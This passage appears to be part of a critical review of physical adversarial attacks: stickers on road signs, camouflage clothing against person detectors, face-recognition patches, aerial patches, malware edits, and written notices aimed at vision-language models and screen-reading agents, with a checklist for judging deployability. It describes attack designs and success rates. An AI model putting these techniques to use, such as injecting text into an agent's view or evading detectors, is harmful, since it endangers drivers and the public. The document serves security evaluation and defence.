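The formula for appearing attacks changes in the same way, with the power applied to the product of the failure rates.

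For RP2 against YOLO v2, with white-box access, the success rates in six ranges of five metres each were as follows.

| 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 56.8% |

Multiplying the six rates without an exponent gives 0.65%. At 30 mph, a car that needs a full second to store a sign travels 13.4 metres while doing so, which makes the exponent 0.37 and the result 15%. If half a second is enough, the result is 2%. The researchers did not know the true storage time, only that one second was enough for the three cars. They averaged over three speeds and 20 storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, which lowers RP2's success rate from 56.8% to 6.6%. The same calculation lowers SIB's rate from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

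Part of RP2's fall comes from its starting average, which the two furthest ranges raise. The six rates match those of the 2023 study, in which YOLO v2 could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Leaving out the two furthest ranges hardly changes the product, since both rates are close to 1, but it lowers the average to 35%, and the fall from there to 6.6% is still large.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. With white-box access, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when counted by frames, but the appearing attack led by 87.6% to 45.1% on the system-level measure. The gap was wider on models the attacker had not used for the optimisation, at 64.2% to 12.4%.

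### What the calculation and the road test leave open

Multiplying the rates wrongly treats the segments as independent. The print, the weather and the camera stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at 25 metres is more likely than usual to work at 20. In the extreme case, where success depends entirely on conditions that day, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate in each segment succeeds in 90% of approaches instead of 59%, and an appearing attack with a 20% rate succeeds in 20% instead of 67%. The true values probably lie in between, so the formulas underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimate how often appearing attacks do.

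The formula makes a second approximation by using each fᵢ, which is a share of frames, as the chance that the car gets through a stretch of road without storing the sign. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the car captures seven or eight frames in five metres. If a single detection were enough to store the sign, an attack that hides it in 90% of frames would prevent the car from storing it over those five metres less than half the time. A car that needs many detections would be easier to attack, but only the manufacturers know which rule their cars follow.

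The experiment also does not show that memory caused the failures. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it stored nothing, and both successful attacks were on C2's stop-sign function, which did store signs. Poor transfer from the surrogates could alone explain most of the 28 failures.

The low speed probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. With a storage time of one second and a 90% success rate in each second, the formula gives a hiding attack a 9% chance at 5 mph and a 68% chance at 30 mph. The researchers kept to 5 mph because that was the car park's speed limit, and some patterns that failed there might work on an ordinary street.

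Three runs per combination are also very few. An attack with a true success rate of p succeeds in three out of three independent runs with probability p³, which is 5% when p is about 37%. At a one-sided 95% bound, three successes are therefore compatible with any true rate from 37% upwards, and three failures with any rate up to 63%. The two attacks on C2 may be much less reliable than "100%" suggests, and no failed combination among the other 28, taken alone, rules out an attack that works half the time.

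Wang and colleagues argue that they could not calculate the significance of individual results because the three runs never differed, but the bound above does not require such variation. The failures are more informative when pooled. If all 28 unsuccessful combinations had a true success rate of 5%, the chance of seeing no success in 84 independent runs would be about 1%. Most of these attacks must have had very little effect on these cars under these conditions. More runs would have been difficult because testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car and the light had to stay the same.

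### Earlier tests on Teslas

Security companies had tested commercial cars several years earlier. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the lane detection of a Model S. The researchers broke into the car's computer and developed the patterns by feeding it altered images directly, but the finished attacks did not require a compromised car.

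The researchers found it hard to hide a lane marking. They judged that even the least conspicuous arrangement of patches that removed the left lane line from the car's display was too obvious for a driver to overlook. Creating a false lane was much easier. A few small stickers on the ground at a junction led the car, with its automatic steering on, across the junction and into the oncoming lane. Hiding is also harder than creating for stored signs, but for a different reason. For lane markings, the researchers suspect that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and covered examples, which made it good at recognising a lane from very little evidence.

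The test is stronger evidence than a dashboard reading because the car itself steered the wrong way. But the report does not give the number of runs, so it shows that the failure was possible but not how often. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with a summary of the work, Tesla said that a driver can override the system at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so.

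The same team made the windscreen wipers start in dry weather. Tesla's software classifies the windscreen as wet or dry from a camera image, and the result controls the wipers without passing through a tracker or planner. The researchers showed patterns on a television in front of the car and used the car's responses to improve them. Tesla objected that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen.

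A year later, McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported a test on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, a Model S and a Model X. The researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign. The same stickers fooled the Mobileye camera, which read 85 mph. They then removed stickers one at a time and ended up with one strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3 and still made the car display 85.

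This error made the car accelerate when the tester switched on adaptive cruise control with a double tap of the lever. The car took 85 mph as its set speed, and the tester braked well before it got there. According to McAfee, the effect seemed to occur only when cruise control was engaged this way. The same tape did not fool a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera, though the researchers describe that test as very limited.

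Map data could catch such an error by showing that the road's limit is 35 mph, not 85. Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were integrating maps that contain the correct limits. Four years later, Wang and colleagues searched the manuals and websites of 13 brands with sign recognition for evidence of a second source, but they found only the camera mentioned for 12 of them.

### False signs and braking

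The appearing attack DiffSign succeeded much more often on commercial cars than the hiding attacks did. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported tests of it in November 2025 on two cars from leading brands, with ten runs for each combination of sign and position. The testers moved the car away between runs to clear its memory, and a passenger in the back seat watched the displays. A false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning appeared in 97% of runs overall.

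This fits the prediction that appearing attacks benefit from a car's memory, but the cars only displayed the signs, and the tests did not measure braking. The researchers tested braking in a simulator, where a car approached a false stop sign ten times. It stopped every time with DiffSign and never with the three older patterns, including SIB's appearing attack.

The difference was mainly in range. On a printed sign filmed outdoors, the detector recognised DiffSign's pattern from up to 30 metres away, but SIB's only from about 15. A single detection at any point as the car approaches may be enough to put a false sign on a display, and the formula for appearing attacks is based on this assumption. To make a car stop, the detection must also come early enough for the planner to act.

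### Driving systems without a separate sign detector

Some newer driving systems are end-to-end, meaning they turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. They have no separate sign detector whose output a tester could check, so researchers measure how the vehicle drives instead of counting missed signs.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. They blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, or inserted faint ghost objects. The other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, worked normally. The driving score fell by as much as 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures.

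The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of the route and commits one of each scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 38 out of 100. The score also drops if the car gets stuck, so a 99% fall does not necessarily mean the car crashed. The tests covered a single route of 1,130 metres. They show that a working lidar does not necessarily protect such a system, but they provide little evidence about what a sticker could do, because the attacker could alter the whole camera image.

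*Off the Rails* (2026) tested an attack that is closer to deployable, using patches designed to work across scenes. The targets were planners that generate a path from camera images, run on recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one representative drive, the patch raised the collision rate of two planners, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, from 16.7% to 33.3%. Over all the drives tested, the share in which DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On the representative drive, the patch never made a planner leave the road or take the wrong side. The harm came mainly from frontal collisions, which a tester who looked only for lane departures would have missed.

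An attack can also target how a vehicle estimates distance instead of how it recognises objects. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated black-and-white stripes interfere with software that estimates depth from camera images. A car could recognise an obstacle correctly and still brake too late, or brake for one that is far away.

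## How the limits differ for people, aerial images, vision-language models and software

A road sign is flat, keeps its shape and looks much like other signs of its type. Other targets lack some or all of these properties, which changes what an attacker has to achieve and what a tester should measure.

### Hiding a person from a camera

People differ in build, clothing and pose, so a pattern that hides them has to work on many different bodies. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised such a pattern on photographs of pedestrians, with white-box access to the detector YOLO v2. They printed it on a board of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person holds in front of the body.

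YOLO v2 gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all, and a class score for "person". The researchers made separate patches to lower the objectness score, the class score and the product of the two.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.3% |
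| Lowers the objectness score | 26.5% |

The 100% figure is true by definition because the researchers treated the detector's own results on the unaltered pictures as the correct answers. All the figures come from patches pasted into image files. Thys and colleagues also filmed the printed board and found that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right place, but they did not count successes.

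Later studies usually scale the patch to the person, making each side 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the body. For someone 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide, the patch is 36 centimetres on each side and covers 15% of the box.

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2019 patch on YOLO v5, using images of a clothed figure rendered from many directions. The patch hid the figure in 12.6% of the images, while randomly generated camouflage clothing hid it in 12.8%. The patch did poorly partly because it is small and out of view from many angles. Repeating the same pattern over the whole outfit raised the rate to 62.1%.

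The paper's own design builds a camouflage texture from small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. It succeeded in 97.5% of the pictures in the same test. A separate simulation varied the distance.

| Distance | Optimised camouflage | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% |

The detector misses people more often at greater distances, whatever they wear, so the gain from optimisation shrinks from 79 percentage points at three metres to 29 at nine. When Wang and colleagues had the clothes made and tested them physically, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

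### Moving cloth

Cloth folds and stretches as its wearer walks, so the printed pattern distorts differently in every frame. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, simulated this movement while optimising a shirt, trousers and a hat against YOLO v3. They gave extra weight to the frames where the detector was most confident, then printed the outfit and filmed 200 clips. They also made versions that left out one part of the method.

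| Version | Frames in which the attack succeeded | Clips in which the detector never found the person |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, an intruder has to stay hidden for the whole clip, so the second column matters more. By that measure, the best outfit failed in about 60% of clips. The usual success rate can be misleading. The frame-by-frame version hid the person in 71% of frames, but it hid them throughout only one clip in 24.

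The successes also cluster. If each frame were independent, a success rate of 86.2% per frame would mean that the chance of staying hidden fell to about 40% after only six frames. The pattern must therefore have worked much better in some clips than in others, perhaps because of the camera angle or the light.

### Clothing against defences and guards

Clothing gives the attacker far more area than a board, and many defences were designed for small patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first enlarged a patch digitally to test it against one defence, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. Making the patch one and a half times as wide, equivalent to about 55 centimetres on the person in the example above, cancelled the defence's benefit.

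They then printed a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning on the spot four metres from the camera. The outfit succeeded in 96.1% of pictures against an undefended Faster R-CNN, and in 64.8% to 98.4% when the same detector used one of nine defences. Two of these defences work by detecting a patch and removing it. They gave the same results as the undefended detector for all four outfits tested, so they apparently did not detect the clothing as a patch.

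Adversarial training was the strongest defence, and beating it required knowledge of the defended model. An outfit designed for the undefended detector succeeded against the adversarially trained one in only 5.5% of pictures. The 64.8% success rate came from an outfit optimised on three models, including the adversarially trained one.

Adding a second type of sensor does not necessarily prevent evasion. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports that clothes tested on five volunteers evaded several detectors that combine visible-light and thermal imaging.

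These patterns stop the software from marking a person, but a guard watching the video still sees that person. The attack is therefore most useful where guards look at the screen only after an automatic alert. At an entrance, a guard would probably question someone holding a large printed board, but patterned clothes are less suspicious. Zhou and colleagues started from photographs of clothes on sale, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not try to make their outfit look natural.

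### Face recognition and liveness checks

A face recognition system crops and aligns the face, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored ones. A dodging attack stops the system from recognising the attacker, which helps a person avoid being matched to a watch list. An impersonation attack makes the system identify the attacker as someone else, which is necessary to open a door locked by face recognition.

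An attacker trying to fool face recognition can change only what they wear or hold near the face, such as spectacle frames, a sticker or a mask. Alignment gives the face nearly the same size and position in each image the model receives, which should make the attack easier than one on a road sign. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the limits of a well-known attack that used printed spectacle frames. The attackers had white-box access, used printable colours and kept the pattern smooth enough to pass as ordinary frames. The attack still worked when the wearer's head turned, but not in all lighting or at all camera distances.

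Few studies test complete products. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 works that used laboratory set-ups and four that used complete systems, such as a phone's unlocking function, in its discussion of physical tests.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on a commercial camera using a phone screen instead of a print. The researchers computed the patches on three public face recognition models and had five volunteers hold the phone near their mouths. Each volunteer tried five personal patches, five times each. The best version made the camera misidentify the volunteer in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. On the camera, the smoothed version did better than the unsmoothed one, which reached 48%, although the researchers had expected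 a screen to make smoothing unnecessary.

All the reported rates are multiples of one in 25, so the five repeats of each patch may have given the same result. That would make the sample closer to 25 trials than 125. With 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the best version is about 37% to 73% and overlaps those for the older methods. The attack was also limited to dodging, and a guard would easily notice a phone held in front of someone's mouth.

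Many face recognition systems add a liveness check to reject photographs, screens and masks. It may detect blinking, prompt the person to move, or test the image for unnatural texture. Someone wearing adversarial glasses can still blink and turn their head, so a texture check is more likely to stop them than a movement check.

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, reported an optical method that got past liveness checks without any optimised pattern. A sheet of glass in front of the camera reflects another person's face from a tablet, and the camera records

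captured image = (1 − R) · real face + R · reflected face,

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in this set-up. For the two faces to look equally bright, the tablet therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the attacker's face, which favours dim surroundings. The method needs no access to the model, and it fooled all the face recognition models tested, though at varying rates.

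The evidence about liveness is weak, however, because no live person took part. The "real" faces were images on a laptop screen, which a liveness check should reject. Even without the attack, the three checks accepted more than 93% of these images as genuine. Their failure to detect the reflection therefore shows little about how well a check that can distinguish a screen from a person would perform.

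### Aircraft seen from above

Satellite and aerial images contain few pixels per object. The aircraft in *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ranged from about 30 by 30 to 300 by 300 pixels. A detailed pattern would disappear on the smallest ones, so the researchers used four plain-coloured squares on each aircraft and searched only for the squares' positions and colours.

The size of each square is 0.15 of the box around the aircraft. If 0.15 refers to the side length, a square on the smallest aircraft is four or five pixels wide, and the four squares together cover 9% of the box. On an airliner with a 60-metre wingspan, each square would be nine metres wide. The shape of the aircraft limits the attacker further, because much of the box is empty ground and a wing may be narrower than the square.

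The attack has score access, and its guided version works in two stages:

1. It slides coloured squares over the aircraft and records where they lower the detector's confidence most.
2. It searches those regions with differential evolution, a method that keeps a set of candidate solutions, combines them and retains the better ones. When a picture contains several aircraft, it can keep an improvement for one without accepting a worse result for another.

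The tests covered 407 aircraft in 100 pictures. The table shows the share that each detector missed.

| Attack | Access | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | None | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att, an earlier attack | Queries | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| ColorFD, unguided | Queries | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, guided | Queries | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |
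| BADEI, an earlier attack | White-box | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |

Plain squares did about as well as a white-box attack. The sensitive regions were similar across detectors, mostly on the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage. Guo and colleagues used this pattern to narrow the search on twin-engined jets, which took fewer queries than searching each aircraft separately.

The physical test is much less convincing. The researchers stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera. YOLOv5u missed all four, but this was a best case, and they warn that changes in viewpoint or scale can disrupt the attack. Woo and Lee's roof patches are better evidence that an overhead attack can work outdoors.

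An aerial view makes attacks easier in some ways, because the camera's angle and distance vary less than they do from a passing car. But the attacker cannot choose the weather, the time of day or the image resolution. ColorFD also needs to query the detector repeatedly, and an organisation that analyses satellite images for defence is unlikely to let outsiders do that, so a realistic attacker would have to rely on transfer from another model.

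### Models that can read

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request and answers in words. Some robots use these models to plan their actions, and some software agents use them to read a screen and decide where to click. An attacker can change only what they can place in the model's view, such as a billboard on a road, or a picture or comment on a website where any visitor can post.

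Because vision-language models can read, an attacker may be able to use written words instead of an optimised pattern. The attacker then needs no surrogate model and does not have to reproduce exact colours. Text relies on an ability that developers deliberately gave the model, rather than on details of one network, so the same words can be tried on any model that reads the language. The attacker may still need queries to compare wordings, but probably far fewer than for a pattern built pixel by pixel.

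The text must also be large enough for the model to read. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a letter 10 centimetres high is 10 pixels high at 10 metres and about 3 pixels high at 30 metres. If a model needs letters 10 pixels high to read them reliably, a line of 20 letters would have to be roughly 1.2 metres long for a camera 10 metres away and 3.6 metres long at 30 metres. Text can therefore take up more space than a sticker on a sign, even though it needs fewer queries.

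People can also read the text, so it is harder to pass off as dirt or decoration. This matters less for an unattended robot or an agent working in the background, because nobody may be watching.

A notice that is easy to write may still fail, because a model can read text without obeying it. The model may describe the notice correctly but treat it as part of the scene, and the product may ask the user to confirm an action. A test therefore has to record whether the robot moved or the agent clicked. It also has to be repeated, because the same model can respond differently to the same picture.

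Attacks on agents that read screens have some of the advantages of a purely digital attack. A screenshot contains exact pixel values and involves no printer, lens or changing light, so a faint optimised pattern can reach the model intact. The pattern may still fail if the software resizes or compresses the screenshot, as happened with Athalye's altered cat. The attacker also controls only part of the screen and usually does not know what else will appear on it.

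### Programs that must keep working

Malware detectors often examine a program without running it. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, records features such as the permissions and web addresses an app contains, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights to decide whether the app is harmful. An attacker can calculate which features to change but cannot simply convert the altered list back into a working app.

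Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the attack by its effect on the real object, and set four conditions that closely match the limits on a road-sign attack.

| Condition | For a program | For a road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The edits that the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it | The region inside the mask |
| Preserved semantics | The program still does what the attacker wants | People still recognise the sign |
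| Plausibility | An analyst takes it for an ordinary program | The patch is small or ordinary enough to pass unnoticed |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives tools that strip out unused code | The pattern survives printing, the camera and resizing |

The attacker looks for a sequence of edits T that meets these conditions and minimises

f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η).

Here z is the original program, φ converts a program into features, and x is the original list of features. The detector classifies the program as harmless when f is below zero. The attacker wants the change δ, but a working edit also has side effects η, such as extra components the added code depends on.

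For example, suppose a harmful app scores 2.5 and each added piece of code should lower the score by 2. Two pieces would bring it to −1.5. If the side effects of each piece raise the score by 0.5, the result is −0.5, which still passes as harmless but with less margin. If they raise it by 1, the result is 0.5 and the attack would fail.

An attack must change the features successfully, and the attacker must be able to make that change in the real object. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that image files meet the second condition because an attacker can set every pixel separately. A printed sticker doesn't allow that control, so road-sign attacks need masks, printable colours and simulated views.

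To test the idea on programs, the researchers added parts of harmless apps to malware without changing its behaviour. They had white-box access to the malware detector DREBIN and to a version hardened against such attacks. The data set contained about 170,000 apps, but the tests used only malware that each detector had caught before the attack, which was 5,330 apps for DREBIN and 4,108 for the hardened version.

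Every app that the researchers managed to modify evaded detection. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which their code-analysis software failed, so it doesn't measure the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

The number of changed features was a poor measure of an attack's size. Against the hardened detector, the attacker had to change more features, but most of the modified apps still resembled ordinary apps in their general statistics. Limiting how many features may change therefore makes the defence look stronger than it is, much as a cap on colour changes is of little use for judging a visible sticker.

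One possible defence is a detector in which added features can only raise the suspicion score. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, this lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and caused many false alarms in earlier work on Windows malware. Another is to run the program, because the attack was designed against detectors that only inspect the code, and the harmful behaviour can still be observed.

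### The four targets compared

| Target | Where the change may go | Measure of size | Realistic access and queries | What weakens the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and faces | Clothing, a held board or phone, glasses, stickers | Share of the body or face | Usually transfer from public models; white-box if the product uses one | Folds, side views, distance, liveness checks, guards |
| Aerial images | Upper surfaces of the object, or the ground beside it | Pixels in the picture and metres on the object | Usually transfer; queries only if the operator allows them | Low resolution, weather, changes in viewpoint |
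| Vision-language models | Notices in the scene, or content posted on a screen | Height of the letters, or area of the pattern | Often open to queries; text may need only a few | Illegible text, resizing, models that ignore instructions in pictures, confirmation by a user |
| Software | Edits that keep the program working | Resemblance to ordinary programs, rather than number of features | White-box for published detectors; otherwise queries or transfer | Removal of unused code, side effects of edits, checks that run the program |

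## How to check a claim that an attack is deployable

An attack's reported success rate can be accurate even if nobody could carry out the attack outside the laboratory. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the field's slow progress, even on simple problems, to weak evaluations. A reader can answer the first questions below from a paper's description of its method, while the last ones need a field test. If a claim fails an early question, the reader can skip the rest.

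1. Which surface carries the change, and can the attacker reach it? Be suspicious if the paper defines the region only by pixel coordinates or lets the pattern spread into the background.
2. How large is the change in centimetres, and how large is the object? A share of the picture is not enough, because it depends on the crop and the distance.
3. What does the attacker know about the model and the scene? Look for information that an outsider would lack. Another bad sign is what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defence seems to hold up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so the researchers probably ran the stronger attack badly.
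4. How many queries does the attack take, including failed attempts? A median over successes alone leaves out the attempts that used up the whole budget. Comparisons need equal budgets too. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, warn that new attacks often beat older ones only under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model.
5. How many separate prints and photographs does the result rest on? Hundreds of video frames of one sticker on one afternoon are closer to a single test than to hundreds.
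6. How often does the model err without the attack? If the paper gives no results for the clean object from the same positions, the model may have been failing anyway. If it gives none for a random pattern of the same size, the patch may work simply by covering something.
7. Over what distances, angles and speeds does it work? One average over the whole range can hide a failure at the distance that matters, as it did in the braking tests with stop signs.
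8. What did the complete product do? A fall in the model's confidence is not yet a missed stop or a silent alarm.
9. What would the attack cost, and is there a cheaper way to get the same result? Many papers count only queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

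### PatchBandit as a test case

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, from June 2026, is a useful paper to try the list on because it sets out to avoid several of these faults. It reports patch size and queries alongside success, and it doesn't count success in simulated views as success on the actual picture. Its attack, PatchBandit, sees an object detector's scores and repeats three steps:

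1. Choose a place. The attack divides the picture into a grid and predicts how well a patch would work in each cell from features such as the local texture and the distance to the nearest object. It varies its predictions at random, more at first than later, so that it also tries places it knows little about.
2. Adjust the pattern. It tries random variations of the patch and moves the pattern towards those that lower the detector's confidence, much as Ilyas and colleagues did.
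3. Enlarge the patch, but only if several rounds have brought no improvement.

An attack succeeds only if it lowers the detector's confidence in the picture's original top class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 counts as a failure. An attack can succeed even if the detector still finds the object but assigns it to another class. In one example, the detector labelled a boat as a cat with a confidence of 0.92.

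The table gives the main results, then the share of pictures on which the attack had succeeded by the time the patch reached a given width. YOLOS is a transformer-based detector. The last three columns are approximate and cover several versions of the attack.

| Detector | Success rate | Median patch area | By 40 pixels | By 80 pixels | By 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 20–30% | 45–50% | 65–70% |
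| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 50–60% | 70–80% | 86–87% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | – | 40–42% | 60% |

For YOLOv5, the success rate at the largest patch size is below the headline rate of 77.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

#### Size and knowledge

The paper calls its patches compact but gives their size only in pixels and as a share of the picture. The figures are consistent with pictures of 416 by 416 pixels, where the median patch against YOLOv5 is 120 pixels wide, or 29% of the picture's width. To fill the same share of a car camera's frame from ten metres away, a board would have to be 5.9 metres across, assuming a frame 2,048 pixels wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Under the same conditions, the median patch against Faster R-CNN would be about two metres across. The paper doesn't compare its patches with random ones, so some of the successes may come from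 merely covering the object.

PatchBandit also uses information that an attacker would not normally have, because it measures the distance to objects using the boxes people drew when labelling the test pictures. A version without these placement features succeeded about as often or slightly more often, on 78.9% of pictures with YOLOv5, 89.6% with Faster R-CNN and 61.3% with YOLOS. The features clearly helped only on Faster R-CNN, where they cut the median number of queries from 353 to 177.

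#### Queries and combined cost

The paper gives two query figures for YOLOv5. One is 1,079 queries, and the other is most likely 49 rounds of 22 queries each. For YOLOS both tables give 290, so the unit is unclear. YOLOS took about a quarter as many queries as YOLOv5 if 290 counts queries, but about six times as many if it counts rounds.

The unit determines which systems the attack could reach. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI how many queries outsiders can send to their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). About 37% said none, 16% said fewer than 100, 13% gave a higher limit and 16% said there was no limit. The rest did not answer. An attack that needs 49 queries could stay within the limits of up to 44% of these systems, but one that needs 1,079 could do so for at most 24%.

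In the same survey, few respondents reported the level of access that many published attacks need. Of the 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of respondents reported. White-box attacks fit even fewer systems, since only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders could both see the model and send it inputs. These shares are at best a rough guide to road-sign systems, because the respondents worked on all kinds of AI and only about 9% of their companies were in the car industry or supplied it.

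PatchBandit defines its combined cost as the median number of queries multiplied by the median patch area, with the area written as a fraction of the picture. The confusion over units affects this figure too, so it has three possible values for YOLOv5.

| Calculation | Combined cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,079 queries × 0.0832 | 90 | Nowhere, though it follows the definition |
| 49 rounds × 0.0832 | 4.08 | Table of fixed-size patches |
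| The same, with both numbers first divided by the success rate | 6.79 | Main results table |

The main table divides by the success rate for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN but not for YOLOS, so readers can't use it to compare the three detectors. Even with that error fixed, the score would be hard to interpret because it multiplies patch area by the number of queries. A patch covering 1% of the picture after 1,000 queries gets the same score as one covering 10% after 100, though an attacker who owns a copy of the target system would much prefer the first.

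The paper's figure of 0.075 for the fall in confidence on Faster R-CNN also cannot be right as labelled. Since 89.7% of the attacks succeeded and each success requires a fall of at least 0.25, both the mean and the median must be higher.

#### The printed test

In the physical test, the researchers printed one patch for a bottle and recorded four conditions with YOLOv5. Without the patch, the detector recognised the bottle with confidence above 0.90.

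| Object and view | Distance | Top answer with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottle, from the front | 40 cm | Chair, 0.59 |
| Original bottle, tilted by 10° | 50 cm | TV monitor, 0.35 |
| Second bottle, from the front | 54 cm | Bottle, 0.41, with the box in the wrong place |
| Third bottle, from the front | 54 cm | Bottle, 0.81, with the box in the wrong place |

The last two cases fail the paper's strict test because the confidence in "bottle" stayed far above 0.10. They are also the only two with new objects, so the evidence that the patch works on objects it was not made for is weak. The first two cases may pass, but the paper reports only the top answer for them, not the remaining confidence in "bottle".

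The distances differ by just 14 centimetres, and nobody tested a complete product. The main results come from patches that were each fitted to one picture, so an attacker could not reuse them on a moving scene. PatchBandit is therefore an effective attack on image files, but there is almost no evidence that it could be deployed.

### What a single score hides

Wei and colleagues, whose survey divides a physical attack into four steps, propose one number for comparing attacks. Their hiPAA score (hexagonal indicator of physical adversarial attack) is

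hiPAA = 0.3 · effectiveness + 0.2 · robustness + 0.2 · stealth + 0.1 · aesthetics + 0.1 · practicability + 0.1 · economics.

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Effectiveness is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack removes. Thirty volunteers rated stealth, aesthetics and practicability on a five-point scale. Economics reflects the cost of materials, which the researchers estimated where a paper did not state it. Robustness measures how many of six factors a paper considered (other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation), not how well the attack worked when they varied.

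Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker and ACS, a 2019 sticker for the camera lens, are two attacks on general image classifiers that show what the total leaves out.

| Component | Toaster sticker | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Robustness | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Stealth | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetics | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Practicability | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Economics | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| hiPAA | 0.66 | 0.66 |

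ACS is hard to see but works about half as well as the toaster sticker, which is effective but easy to see. Swapping the weights for effectiveness and stealth would put ACS ahead, 0.70 to 0.59. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights do not suit every situation, and they advise caution with the effectiveness figures, which they took from papers with different data and measures.

A more basic problem is that the score adds its components together, while a real-world attack has to meet every limit at once. With these weights, a sticker that never fooled any model could still score 0.7, more than either attack in the table. ViewFool, which searches for camera angles that make a classifier err, shares the highest score among attacks on general classifiers (0.81) even though it has the lowest practicability rating. No component directly measures the attacker's access to the model or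 the number of queries. A tester is better off keeping the six numbers separate and rejecting an attack that fails on any essential one.

### Would a real attacker bother?

A bag hides a stop sign more easily than any optimised sticker. Gilmer and colleagues add that designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind blows signs over and some junctions lack the sign they should have. A car that can handle a missing sign can also handle one that a sticker has hidden. Planning for missing signs is therefore a fairly good defence against hiding attacks, but it doesn't help against a false sign or a 35 mph limit that the car reads as 85.

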